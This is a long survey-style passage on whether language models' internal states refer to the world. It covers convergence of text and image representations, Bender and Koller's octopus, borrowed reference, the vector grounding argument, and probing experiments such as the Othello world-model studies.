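If text and images led networks to the same structure, that structure would more plausibly reflect the world that people write about and photograph. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, based the hypothesis described in the previous section partly on a comparison of 78 image networks. They also compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they checked how many of its nearest neighbors in the image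 network had captions that were also nearest neighbors of its own caption in the language model. The overlap was greater for better language models but reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a good match obscured by noise or a poor match.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn vectors whose similarity approximates the following quantity, plus a constant:

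log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together, so the quantity measures how much more often they do than chance would predict. Suppose every event had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either. Pictures would then occur near each other with the same probabilities as the events they show, and so would descriptions, so networks trained on either would learn the same table of similarities. Real data don't match events one to one in this way. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

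Text networks seem to share a lot of structure with one another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that turn a whole text into one vector. A translator between two such networks was trained on vectors of different texts, so it never saw the same text in both forms. The translated vectors had to be hard to distinguish from the target network's own vectors, keep their similarities to one another, and return close to their starting point when translated back. In tests on twenty combinations of networks, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82 to 100 percent of cases.

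These results are impressive but uneven. For six of the twenty combinations, comparing the vectors without translation identified the correct target at least 99 percent of the time, so those networks were similar to begin with. When Jha and colleagues applied their translators to medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 percent depending on the networks.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder task of matching words to images. Their method is a larger version of the four-word puzzle. They averaged the vectors for each category of image and each category of text, then searched for the pairing that best aligned the two tables of distances. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that the method matched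 up to 100 percent of categories correctly in a ten-category test. An image classifier built this way correctly classified 51.1 percent of a standard set of images, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing.

However, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to find sets of categories that were likely to match. They also showed that agreement between the tables falls steadily as more of the correct pairs are shuffled. They noted that their results hold even for networks with random initial values. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the images and texts themselves rather than from anything the networks learned.

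Later work found less convergence than the 2024 results suggested. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for chance by comparing each score with the scores for randomly shuffled data, and much of the reported match disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement on which items are neighbors still increased with scale, but the distances between those neighbors did not show the same agreement. This matters for the puzzle because its solution relied on distances.

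Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement between text and image networks on nearest neighbors is also mostly coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so a picture's ten nearest neighbors might not be very similar to it, and two networks could share a neighbor simply because the set contained no closer match. With 15 million pairs, the overlap between one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the overlaps for pairs of image networks and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in larger sets.

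The reason seems to be that the networks organize details differently. An image network may match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model may match the picture's caption to one about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues also compared full tables of distances, using longer captions. Agreement between image networks and language models was only 51 to 58 percent of the level among image networks. Lengthening the captions increased agreement up to between 100 and 250 words, then made little difference. Recent language models did not continue the trend toward closer agreement, at least when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

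So the evidence for shared broad categories is stronger than the evidence for shared details within them. In the puzzle with two animals and two vehicles, broad agreement might let us work out that "fep" and "wug" go with the animals, but not which of them goes with the cat.

### Whether convergence answers Harnad

Ramidi and Scharp are more optimistic about what convergence implies. People who write about hiking mention mountains and trails together because they encounter them together, and photographs of hikes show both for the same reason. Patterns in the world as people experience it cause patterns in text and images, and networks learn those patterns. Ramidi and Scharp think this explains why separately trained networks have similar structures. They also suggest that this causal link could solve the symbol grounding problem, because "having the right co-occurrence patterns that are caused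 in the right way" would be enough to ground a model's words.

They present this as a sketch, and warn that researchers' methods may make different networks look alike and that all the data come from humans on Earth. They reject the idea, which they take to be Huh and colleagues' view, that the networks have discovered the fundamental structure of reality. "Dragon" has similar neighbors in English and Portuguese, such as the words for serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. The example is a good objection to that idea, and it also shows that a word can have a matching place in two networks without referring to anything.

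Their proposal depends more on causes than on convergence. If text about mountains grounds a model's word "mountain" because mountains helped cause the text, it would do so even if no image network had a similar structure. Two networks trained on the same meaningless strings might also converge, but that would not give the strings meaning. The phrase "in the right way" also leaves open Harnad's question to Fodor about what makes a causal connection the right one.

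Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that relations between words can pass on a connection to the world that people have already made, but cannot create one by themselves. Rhee holds that people's dealings with the world affect how they relate words to one another, and that training turns these patterns into relations among numbers.

The philosopher Anders Søgaard has proposed connecting words to images more directly, by giving an AI system a mapping from a language model's vectors to those of an image network. Eichholtz raises three objections in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, one of which is that the methods for finding the mapping introduce "semantic contamination", so the system does not learn reference for itself. When people supply matched pairs of words and images, for example, the pairs already contain part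 of the answer. Schnaus and colleagues used no such pairs, but their method still relied on images already sorted into categories.

Eichholtz also argues that a match in geometry is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Newman's coins support the claim that it is not sufficient. The mapping also has the same problem as tying a word to a mental image. If the image vector is not already about horses, mapping the word to it cannot make the word about horses.

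The remaining objection, which Eichholtz raises, is that the system's vectors lack the kind of history that teleosemantics requires. A mapping that researchers calculate between two finished networks does not supply one. But the vectors could acquire such a history if a robot used the mapping to find horses when people asked for them, and feedback on its successes and failures adjusted the mapping. The objection therefore does not justify Eichholtz's claim that the whole approach is a dead end.

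## Whether a system trained on text can refer to the world

The structure of a text cannot by itself determine what its words refer to. But language models are trained on text by people who were writing about real things, and some philosophers think this history connects a model to those things. By contrast, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot, even in principle, learn what the text means.

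### The octopus and the cable

Two English-speaking castaways, A and B, live on neighboring islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

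The octopus can manage small talk. When A mentions a pretty sunset, it can send the kind of remark that B used to make about sunsets. When A announces that she has built a coconut catapult, "Cool idea!" is a good enough answer. Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. Bender and Koller think the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. *Neural language models*, Bender's slides for an introductory computational linguistics course at the University of Washington, shows that GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, answered the plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned any meaning, and that its earlier messages made sense to A only because she supplied their meaning herself.

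Current models would give A better advice than the octopus did. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer questions of this kind plausibly. They therefore retell the story with an octopus so capable that the castaways may never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that its signals mean nothing, since it has no apparent connection to coconuts or bears. Good answers are evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would fail, but they don't weaken this intuition about meaning.

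Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across by using it. A listener understands an expression if she recovers the intent behind it. Because training text contains many examples of *e* but none of *i*, Bender and Koller infer that no system trained on text alone can learn how the two are related.

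*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) remarks that this definition rules out understanding in systems that deal only with form. That is nearly right, but it also assumes that such systems can't infer what speakers intend from form alone. Data can be evidence about things they don't contain, as footprints are evidence about a burglar, and Bender and Koller describe language as rich in cues to what speakers intend. They think only someone who already knows the language can use those cues, and that children get to know it by interacting with people. Children do not learn a language from television or radio alone, and they learn words faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it. These findings are good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about an octopus or a network that learns in a different way from far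 more text.

Ramidi and Scharp call the creature a "statistician octopus" and argue that text contains enough relational structure to approximate sensory grounding. If so, the octopus could work out a lot about how coconuts resemble and differ from other things. But an accurate map of those relations could still fail to be about coconuts, for the reasons Newman and Putnam gave.

### How much assertions can teach

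Bender and Koller's other example is easier to study precisely. A model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but it never sees what any of the programs do when they run. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output. They admit that this is unfair because the training data lack what the task requires, and they say that this reason is instructive.

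Critics noticed that code contains indirect evidence of what it computes. Programmers write tests, such as a line that sets *x* to 3 followed by a line asserting that *x* equals 3, and they usually expect their assertions to hold. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could work out about meaning from a perfect supply of such assertions.

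In their model, every expression *e* has a value ⟦*e* | κ⟧ in a context κ, the text before and after it. In a language of sums, for example, the value of "2+6" is 8 when "+4" follows it. The learner has no access to these values. It can only query an "assertion oracle", which always reports correctly whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle is meant to give the learner more help than real text could.

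The learner must turn each expression into a code. A separate program, which has no access to the oracle, then receives two codes and a context and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If the program is always right, the learner has emulated the language.

Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's code. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. Two expressions get the same code only if they have the same value. In the language of sums, for example, "2+2" and "3+1" both get the code for "4".

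Most languages are not transparent. A variable can be 2 in one Python program and 7 in another, and "she" can refer to different people in different conversations. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which each program checks whether a number *n* written in it is less than a hidden number *M*. *M* is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one of them it is infinite. To emulate a language, the learner has to work out which values of *n* make the check true.

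Suppose *M* is infinite. The oracle confirms that the check is true for every *n* the learner asks about. Eventually the learner has to stop and produce its codes. If the largest *n* it tried was 1,000, it would have received the same answers and produced the same codes had *M* been 1,001. But when *n* is 5,000, the check is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1,001. The codes must therefore be wrong for at least one of these languages. The same argument applies, with larger numbers, however many questions the learner asks before it stops.

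The proof is valid, but it has less to do with grounding than the paper's title suggests. It requires the learner to be right about every one of infinitely many programs. If no program contained a number above one million, about twenty questions would be enough, because the learner could halve the range of possible values each time. Being able to run the programs without inspecting *M* directly would not help, since each run shows only whether the check is true for one value of *n*. The learner fails because finite evidence cannot establish a claim about every number, and a person would fail for the same reason.

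Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder, but they do not claim to have proved anything about them. What "that" refers to, for instance, can depend on surroundings that no text describes. Their positive result is also limited, because the codes record which expressions have the same value but nothing connects the code for "4" to the number four. Success would amount to a perfect structural correspondence, and they accept that if meaning consists of identifying things in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it.

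### Borrowed names

The octopus and the assertion oracle both concern what a system can *learn* about meaning, but people often refer to things they have learned almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student called Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which claimed that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, and Luke could not have recognized Peano. Even so, his word refers to Peano, and he has said something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

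The difference is where the words came from. On the account the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, someone first names a thing, other people pick up the name from them, and each later use refers to the thing at the start of the chain. Luke joined the chain for "Peano" by reading a sentence written by someone already on it. Putnam added that people rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because by "beech" she means the tree experts call a beech.

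Bender and Koller treat a model's training data as form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that every use of the name "Peano" in the data has a history that leads back to Peano. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who would describe it wrongly if asked. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that a lack of contact with the world is no special obstacle to reference, and they don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had also defended reference for AI systems on externalist grounds in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Unlike Mandelkern and Linzen, they thought the standard externalist theories were too biased toward human beings to apply to such systems unchanged.

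### Using a name as others do

A causal chain connecting a word to a thing is not enough for reference. Suppose Luke's friend likes the sound of "Peano" and gives the name to her cat. Her use of the word descends from the mathematician's name, but she is talking about the cat because she doesn't intend to use the word as Luke used it. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a language model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, and they call this question tricky.

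Perhaps members of a community have to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. A language model would have little difficulty with this, since these inferences connect words to other words and text is full of them.

It is harder to say what intentions a speaker needs in order to refer. Requiring her to intend the word for whatever fits her beliefs would be too strict, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Requiring her to think about her linguistic community would also be too strict, because small children refer to things without such thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that a speaker needs only an implicit intention to use the word in line with its history among other speakers. Luke clearly meets this condition, unlike ants. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it, and note that someone might argue that intending requires consciousness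 or goals of one's own.

Training imposes something like this condition. A model that used "Peano" in ways people don't would make worse predictions, and training would correct it. On a theory that ties content to function, the function of conforming to other people's usage might play the same role as Luke's implicit intention. But training rewards agreement with people's *text*, and a system could match the text without referring to the same things. Luke intends to talk about the same man as the author he read. Whether training produces anything like this intention depends on what a model's internal states are about, which is the original question.

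Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and eventually writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and people may accept that he refers to Peano because they already accept that he has wants and intentions. The case will not persuade anyone who doubts that a language model has these.

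### Reference without a speaker

Words can refer even when what produced them had no intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this case to work out how a language model's sentences could have meaning if the model is only a tool for passing on what people wrote.

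The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through much simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human text. Each copied "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because its word order is an accident. Another program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces each name with a random one. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original sentence and so the word order is not an accident.

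They propose that a new sentence can inherit meaning if the program is causally sensitive to the right features of its human sources. As a rough test, they ask whether the output would have a feature if the sources had it, and lack it if the sources lacked it. According to Mandelkern and Linzen's summary, the relevant feature for language models is intelligibility. Models write intelligible sentences because they learned from intelligible ones.

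Lederman and Mahowald call this reference derivative and reserve "basic" for reference by something with beliefs, desires and intentions. They also raise a problem for their own defense, which is that models seem to invent new names for things they have just created. Such a name can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. They count this as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions after all, on the assumption that a system has beliefs and intentions whenever these explain its behavior well.

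There is a good case that when a model writes "Peano", the word refers to Peano. This is a modest result, because a photocopy of Luke's text message also refers to Peano, and the photocopy's meaning is entirely derived. Harnad was asking about states inside the system, such as the thought about Peano that Luke has and the photocopy lacks.

### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière put the question directly to a model's internal states. Their argument has this form:

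1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and was selected because carrying the information helped the system succeed.
2. People's text carries information about the world, so the states of a model trained on it can do so too.
3. Some training selects states because of the information about the world that they carry.
4. So some states in some language models refer to things in the world.

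Premise 1 combines a causal theory with teleosemantics. The information condition connects the state to the thing, and the selection condition makes error possible.

For premise 2, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that what people perceive and do shapes what they write. The link between a model and uranium is long and runs through many writers, but people also know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, instruments and other people. In their 2026 blog post, they admit that a model trained on text differs substantially from a person in one way, since it depends on such links for everything, while a person who reads about quarks has also seen and touched many other things.

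Their main support for premise 3 is fine-tuning, the further training on feedback that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the text it learned from mentions Sydney more often than Canberra. Raters who value accuracy will prefer "Canberra", and training will strengthen the internal states that lead to that answer. A state that carries information about which city is the capital will help with many such questions, while one that only reflects which city people mention most will often lead to wrong answers. If training keeps the first state because of the information it carries, the state acquires the function of carrying that information. When it later leads the model to say that Sydney is the capital, it misrepresents the world, however users interpret the answer.

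However, raters reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favor "Sydney". Their beliefs are a proxy for the truth, meaning something that matches the intended target during training but can differ from it later. The state's function might therefore be to track what raters believe, just as the network trained on labeled photographs might detect only what people would label a fly. The strength of this objection depends on how raters check the answers. If they look up each capital in an atlas, the facts explain the model's rewards much better than the raters' prior opinions do, but if they go by what sounds right, the argument that the state tracks the facts is much weaker.

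Premise 3 also makes a claim about what happens inside a particular network. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has many useful states from predicting text, so a state's survival does not show that fine-tuning selected it. The state must have contributed to the answers that people rewarded. A heart's contribution is clear because an animal dies when its heart stops pumping, but a model might carry plenty of information about capitals that it never used to produce the rewarded answers.

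### Prediction alone, cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction can sometimes meet the selection condition without fine-tuning. Some text contains tasks with a right answer, such as textbook exercises. These usually come with the correct solution, so a model has to get the exercise right to predict the next line. The idea works best in narrow, rule-governed domains such as board games. The legal moves depend on the position of the pieces, so a model that learns to predict moves may come to track that position.

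Ordinary writing is a harder case than chess, because what people write next depends on what they believe and on what they want readers to believe. A model can predict text well by repeating a common mistake, as the example of Poland's capital showed. The argument from prediction is therefore stronger for chess than for geography, and the case for everyday topics has to rest mostly on the argument from fine-tuning.

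Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that neither a camera nor a body is sufficient or necessary for referential grounding. A model that receives photographs still needs the right history of learning, or its states may represent only patterns of pixels. Similarly, attaching a language model to a robot may not ground the model's internal states if the robot's movements never shape them. These examples show that a camera or a body is not sufficient. The claim that neither is necessary has less independent support. It follows if a text-only model meets both conditions and premise 1 is true, so it gives someone who doubts the argument no extra reason to believe it.

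### What the critics reject

Harnad rejects premise 1. He can grant that text carries information about apples and that training favors states that carry it, and still hold that a learner must first ground enough words directly. The example of quarks does not refute him, because people who read about quarks have already grounded enough other words directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière would need to show that a system can depend on other people's contact with the world for *all* of its words. Their theory implies that it can, but Harnad would regard that as a reason to doubt the theory.

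Cojocariu accepts more of their case, including their reasons for setting aside the other four kinds of grounding. But he still considers the problem unsolved, so he must deny either that meeting the two conditions is enough for referential grounding or that language models meet them.

Two readers of the blog post made more general objections. Wolfgang Stegemann rejects any explanation of meaning by causes and functions, and says that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. His position is coherent, but it counts equally against every theory that tries to explain how brain states get their content. Coelho Mollo and Millière also make no claim about understanding. Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device that can keep an oven at a set temperature, since engineers also tune the controller's internal states for successful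 behavior. The natural reply is that the controller may well have a state that is about temperature, in the same thin sense. This is surprising, but not much more so than saying that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge.

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the grounding problem does not arise for language models. He holds that the problem belongs to the theory that thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols, and that people need not describe language models that way. He therefore rejects the question that the four-step argument answers. Harnad did direct his problem at that theory, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's version concerns patterns of activations, and one can ask what such a pattern is about without assuming it is a symbol in a mental code.

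Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models bypass the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they work on content that people have already grounded. Their argument, which is close to Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative reference, accepts that the text carries information about the world but denies that the model's states therefore have content of their own. It must then also deny that training gives them such content.

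The disagreement matters in practice. If a model's output has only the meaning that people give it, a competent reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense has understood it fully. If the output gets its meaning from the model's internal states, Coelho Mollo and Millière note, users can misinterpret it, just as people misinterpret each other. They also suspect that a model's states may divide up the world differently from human concepts, because its training was so unlike a human life. A state that usually leads a model to write "gold" might be about a slightly different category, and a user who read the word in the ordinary way would then misunderstand what the state is about.

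## How to test what a network's states represent

Researchers can investigate what a network's states are about without relying on its answers. They can record all of its activations, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a whole brain. These methods provide evidence about what a state represents only if a test can distinguish the proposed content from the alternatives.

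### Prediction across environments

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, a 2018 blog post, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests a simple standard. An internal variable *X* is a symbol for an external variable *x*, in a given set of environments, if knowing *X* lets someone predict *x* well in those environments. Armstrong thinks much work on grounding has been about how symbols could have meaning in theory, when it should have been about whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept.

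One of his suggested measures is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *x*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *X*)

*H*(*x*) is the uncertainty about *x* beforehand, and *H*(*x* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *X*. Both are measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time has only about 0.72 bits, because "heads" is usually the right guess.

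In Armstrong's example, people train a network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. They may think it is learning to classify animals when it is actually learning to classify colors. Suppose it outputs 1 for every black animal and 0 for every white one, and we test it on three sets of 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures | Bits shared with "black" | Bits shared with "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 black cats, 500 white dogs | 1 | 1 |
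| 400 black cats, 100 white cats, 100 black dogs, 400 white dogs | 1 | 0.28 |
| 250 black cats, 250 white cats, 250 black dogs, 250 white dogs | 1 | 0 |

With only black cats and white dogs, the output reveals both the color and the species, so it removes the full bit of uncertainty about each. In the 400/100 set, half the animals are cats, so the uncertainty about species again starts at 1 bit. An output of 1 means the animal is one of the 500 black ones, of which 400 are cats. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. It is the same for an output of 0, because 400 of the 500 white animals are dogs. The output therefore shares about 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information with "cat". With 250 of each combination, half the animals of each color are cats, so the output gives no information about species.

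Armstrong argues that as long as the network sees only black cats and white dogs, there is no real question about whether its output means "cat" or "black", because the two words are synonyms in that environment. To separate the two meanings, someone has to show the network a white cat or a black dog. This makes the disjunction problem more practical, since researchers can look for cases that have one candidate property but not the other.

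Armstrong also applies the definition to the thermostat. In a laboratory, its internal state matches the temperature almost perfectly. In ordinary life, somebody might leave its thermometer in the sun or replace the wire between the thermometer and the thermostat, and the state would then match the current in the wire but not the room's temperature. He concludes that the thermostat is measuring current. A person who wanted to know the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, so a person's estimate stays accurate in many more environments. A clever enough adversary could still fool the person, and Armstrong expects that even a superintelligent robot would be wrong in some environments. On his view, a symbol is grounded only for a certain range of environments.

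The thermostat example also shows a weakness of this approach. If we say the thermostat's state represents current rather than temperature because current predicts the state more reliably, we should also say the frog's state represents the light on its retina rather than the fly. The most reliable predictor will usually be whatever is closest to the state in the causal chain, so this approach runs into the distance problem again.

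Mutual information also doesn't account for error. If the color detector's output were reversed, giving 0 for black animals, it would still share 1 bit with "black", because anyone who knew about the reversal could work out the color from the output. The definition doesn't require the system to use its internal variable either. A tree's rings predict its age very well, and the only reason not to call them a symbol for its age is that a tree is not an agent. One reader commented that Armstrong assumes the gap between symbols and the world has already been bridged when he takes variables as his basic unit.

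### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds the missing conditions. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of a network's input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
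- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding describes these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. She intends them to be compatible with Millikan's and Neander's theories and with theories based on inferential role. Her main contribution is a test for each building block.

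She invents an example about BERT, a language model that people can train further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In it, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, and then tests it on examples left out of its training. The probe's loss *L* on these examples is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, so confident correct predictions make *L* small. *L* cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known. The activations therefore carry at least *H* − *L* bits about the label, where *H* is the uncertainty before they are known. For example, if nouns and verbs are equally common, *H*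 is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher can intervene on its activations so that probes become less certain about that property, while leaving all other information intact. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in the way one would expect from losing it. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. An intervention that removes information about whether the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50 percent. If the model instead switches to "was" 99 percent of the time and "were" 1 percent, the intervention has changed something about tense, and the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

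To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations to encode the correct value. If BERT rejected the sentence because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Harding distinguishes this from a case in which the activations carry no information about whether a word is a noun or a verb. BERT would then have no representation of that property, so it could not misrepresent it.

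*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so the criteria for diagnosing representation can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the criterion redundant for its purposes. Leaving it out may be reasonable for engineers who want to find and edit a network's states. It is a mistake for the grounding problem, because the possibility of error distinguishes a representation from something like tree rings, which correlate with a tree's age but cannot be wrong about it.

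*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task. The same activations could represent a word's grammatical number when a model completes sentences but not when it performs another task, so a successful test supports a less general claim. Harding deliberately made the criteria relative to a task, for which the researcher chooses the inputs and a measure of output quality. This lets her set the grounding problem aside. She points out that even if models can represent the world, someone still has to find out which features of it they represent.

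These tests cannot show by themselves that a state has intrinsic meaning, because they count a state as wrong if correcting it improves the output by the researcher's measure. A researcher who scored BERT by how often it accepted ungrammatical sentences would reach different verdicts about the same activations. To show that the standard does not depend on her, a researcher would also need the kind of evidence from the network's training that teleosemantics requires.

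### What probes and interventions can miss

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that if representing something just means carrying information about it, as some theories of content hold, then a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and nothing in principle prevents a language model from representing the world. But a theory that simple has difficulty explaining error, and a successful probe is weak evidence that a state does more than carry information.

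One reason is that the probe may learn to work out a property that the network itself doesn't represent. A network's activations preserve most of the information in its input, so a powerful classifier might learn to identify nouns, rhymes or the capital of any country in a sentence, even from activations that did little more than copy the sentence. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, often linear ones, which only compute weighted sums of the activations. They also train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If that probe succeeds too, it must be memorizing individual words. Another control is to apply the probe to an untrained network.

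Even if the network itself computed the information, later layers may not use it, just as the body makes no use of the thumping of the heart. A probe for "cat" will also succeed on the activations of a color detector if all the cats in the test are black. The probe tests only for the property researchers trained it to detect, and they may not have thought of another that better describes what the activations represent.

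Interventions can test whether a network uses the information in its activations, but they can have side effects. The same activations carry information about many properties, so removing information about one may damage information about others. Researchers can check for this damage with more probes, but only for properties they have thought of. Harding criticizes a popular method that trains a linear probe, erases the directions the probe relied on, and repeats this until linear probes fail. The method can erase information about other properties as well, and a nonlinear probe may still recover the property the researchers meant to remove.

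Another method replaces a network's activations for one sentence with its activations for a second sentence that differs only in the property being tested. This assumes that the network represents the second sentence correctly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Later layers may also compensate for a change to an early layer, so an unchanged output does not prove that the network was not using the information.

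Harding accepts that it may sometimes be indeterminate which of two properties the activations represent. This can happen when the properties occurred together in training and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known attempt to run tests like these used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color many times, so the position depends on the moves in a complicated way.

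Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games that a program had generated by choosing random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "C5", as arbitrary tokens, with no information about the rules, the existence of a board or which squares were adjacent. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a model on data that excluded every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, it still chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time, so it could not have been relying on memorized games.

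They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer. On a network with random values, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time, and always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47 percent of the time. The random network is an important control because it had learned nothing, yet a probe could still get a fair amount of information from its activations, which depended on the list of moves.

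The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the original probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. When they trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

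The 75 percent is roughly what a probe would score if it recognized the empty squares, which are about half of the total, and guessed the color of every disc. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction in the activations corresponds to "black". Coding the board this way suits the network's task, because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". This is a real case of the problem in the cat example, since the label researchers first chose was only loosely related to what the network had learned.

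Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board state that its activations represent. They changed the activations so that a probe would decode a different owner for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They took the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* was the number of legal moves on that board, and counted the illegal moves in this set and the legal moves missing from it.

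| Change | Average errors without intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Nanda and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

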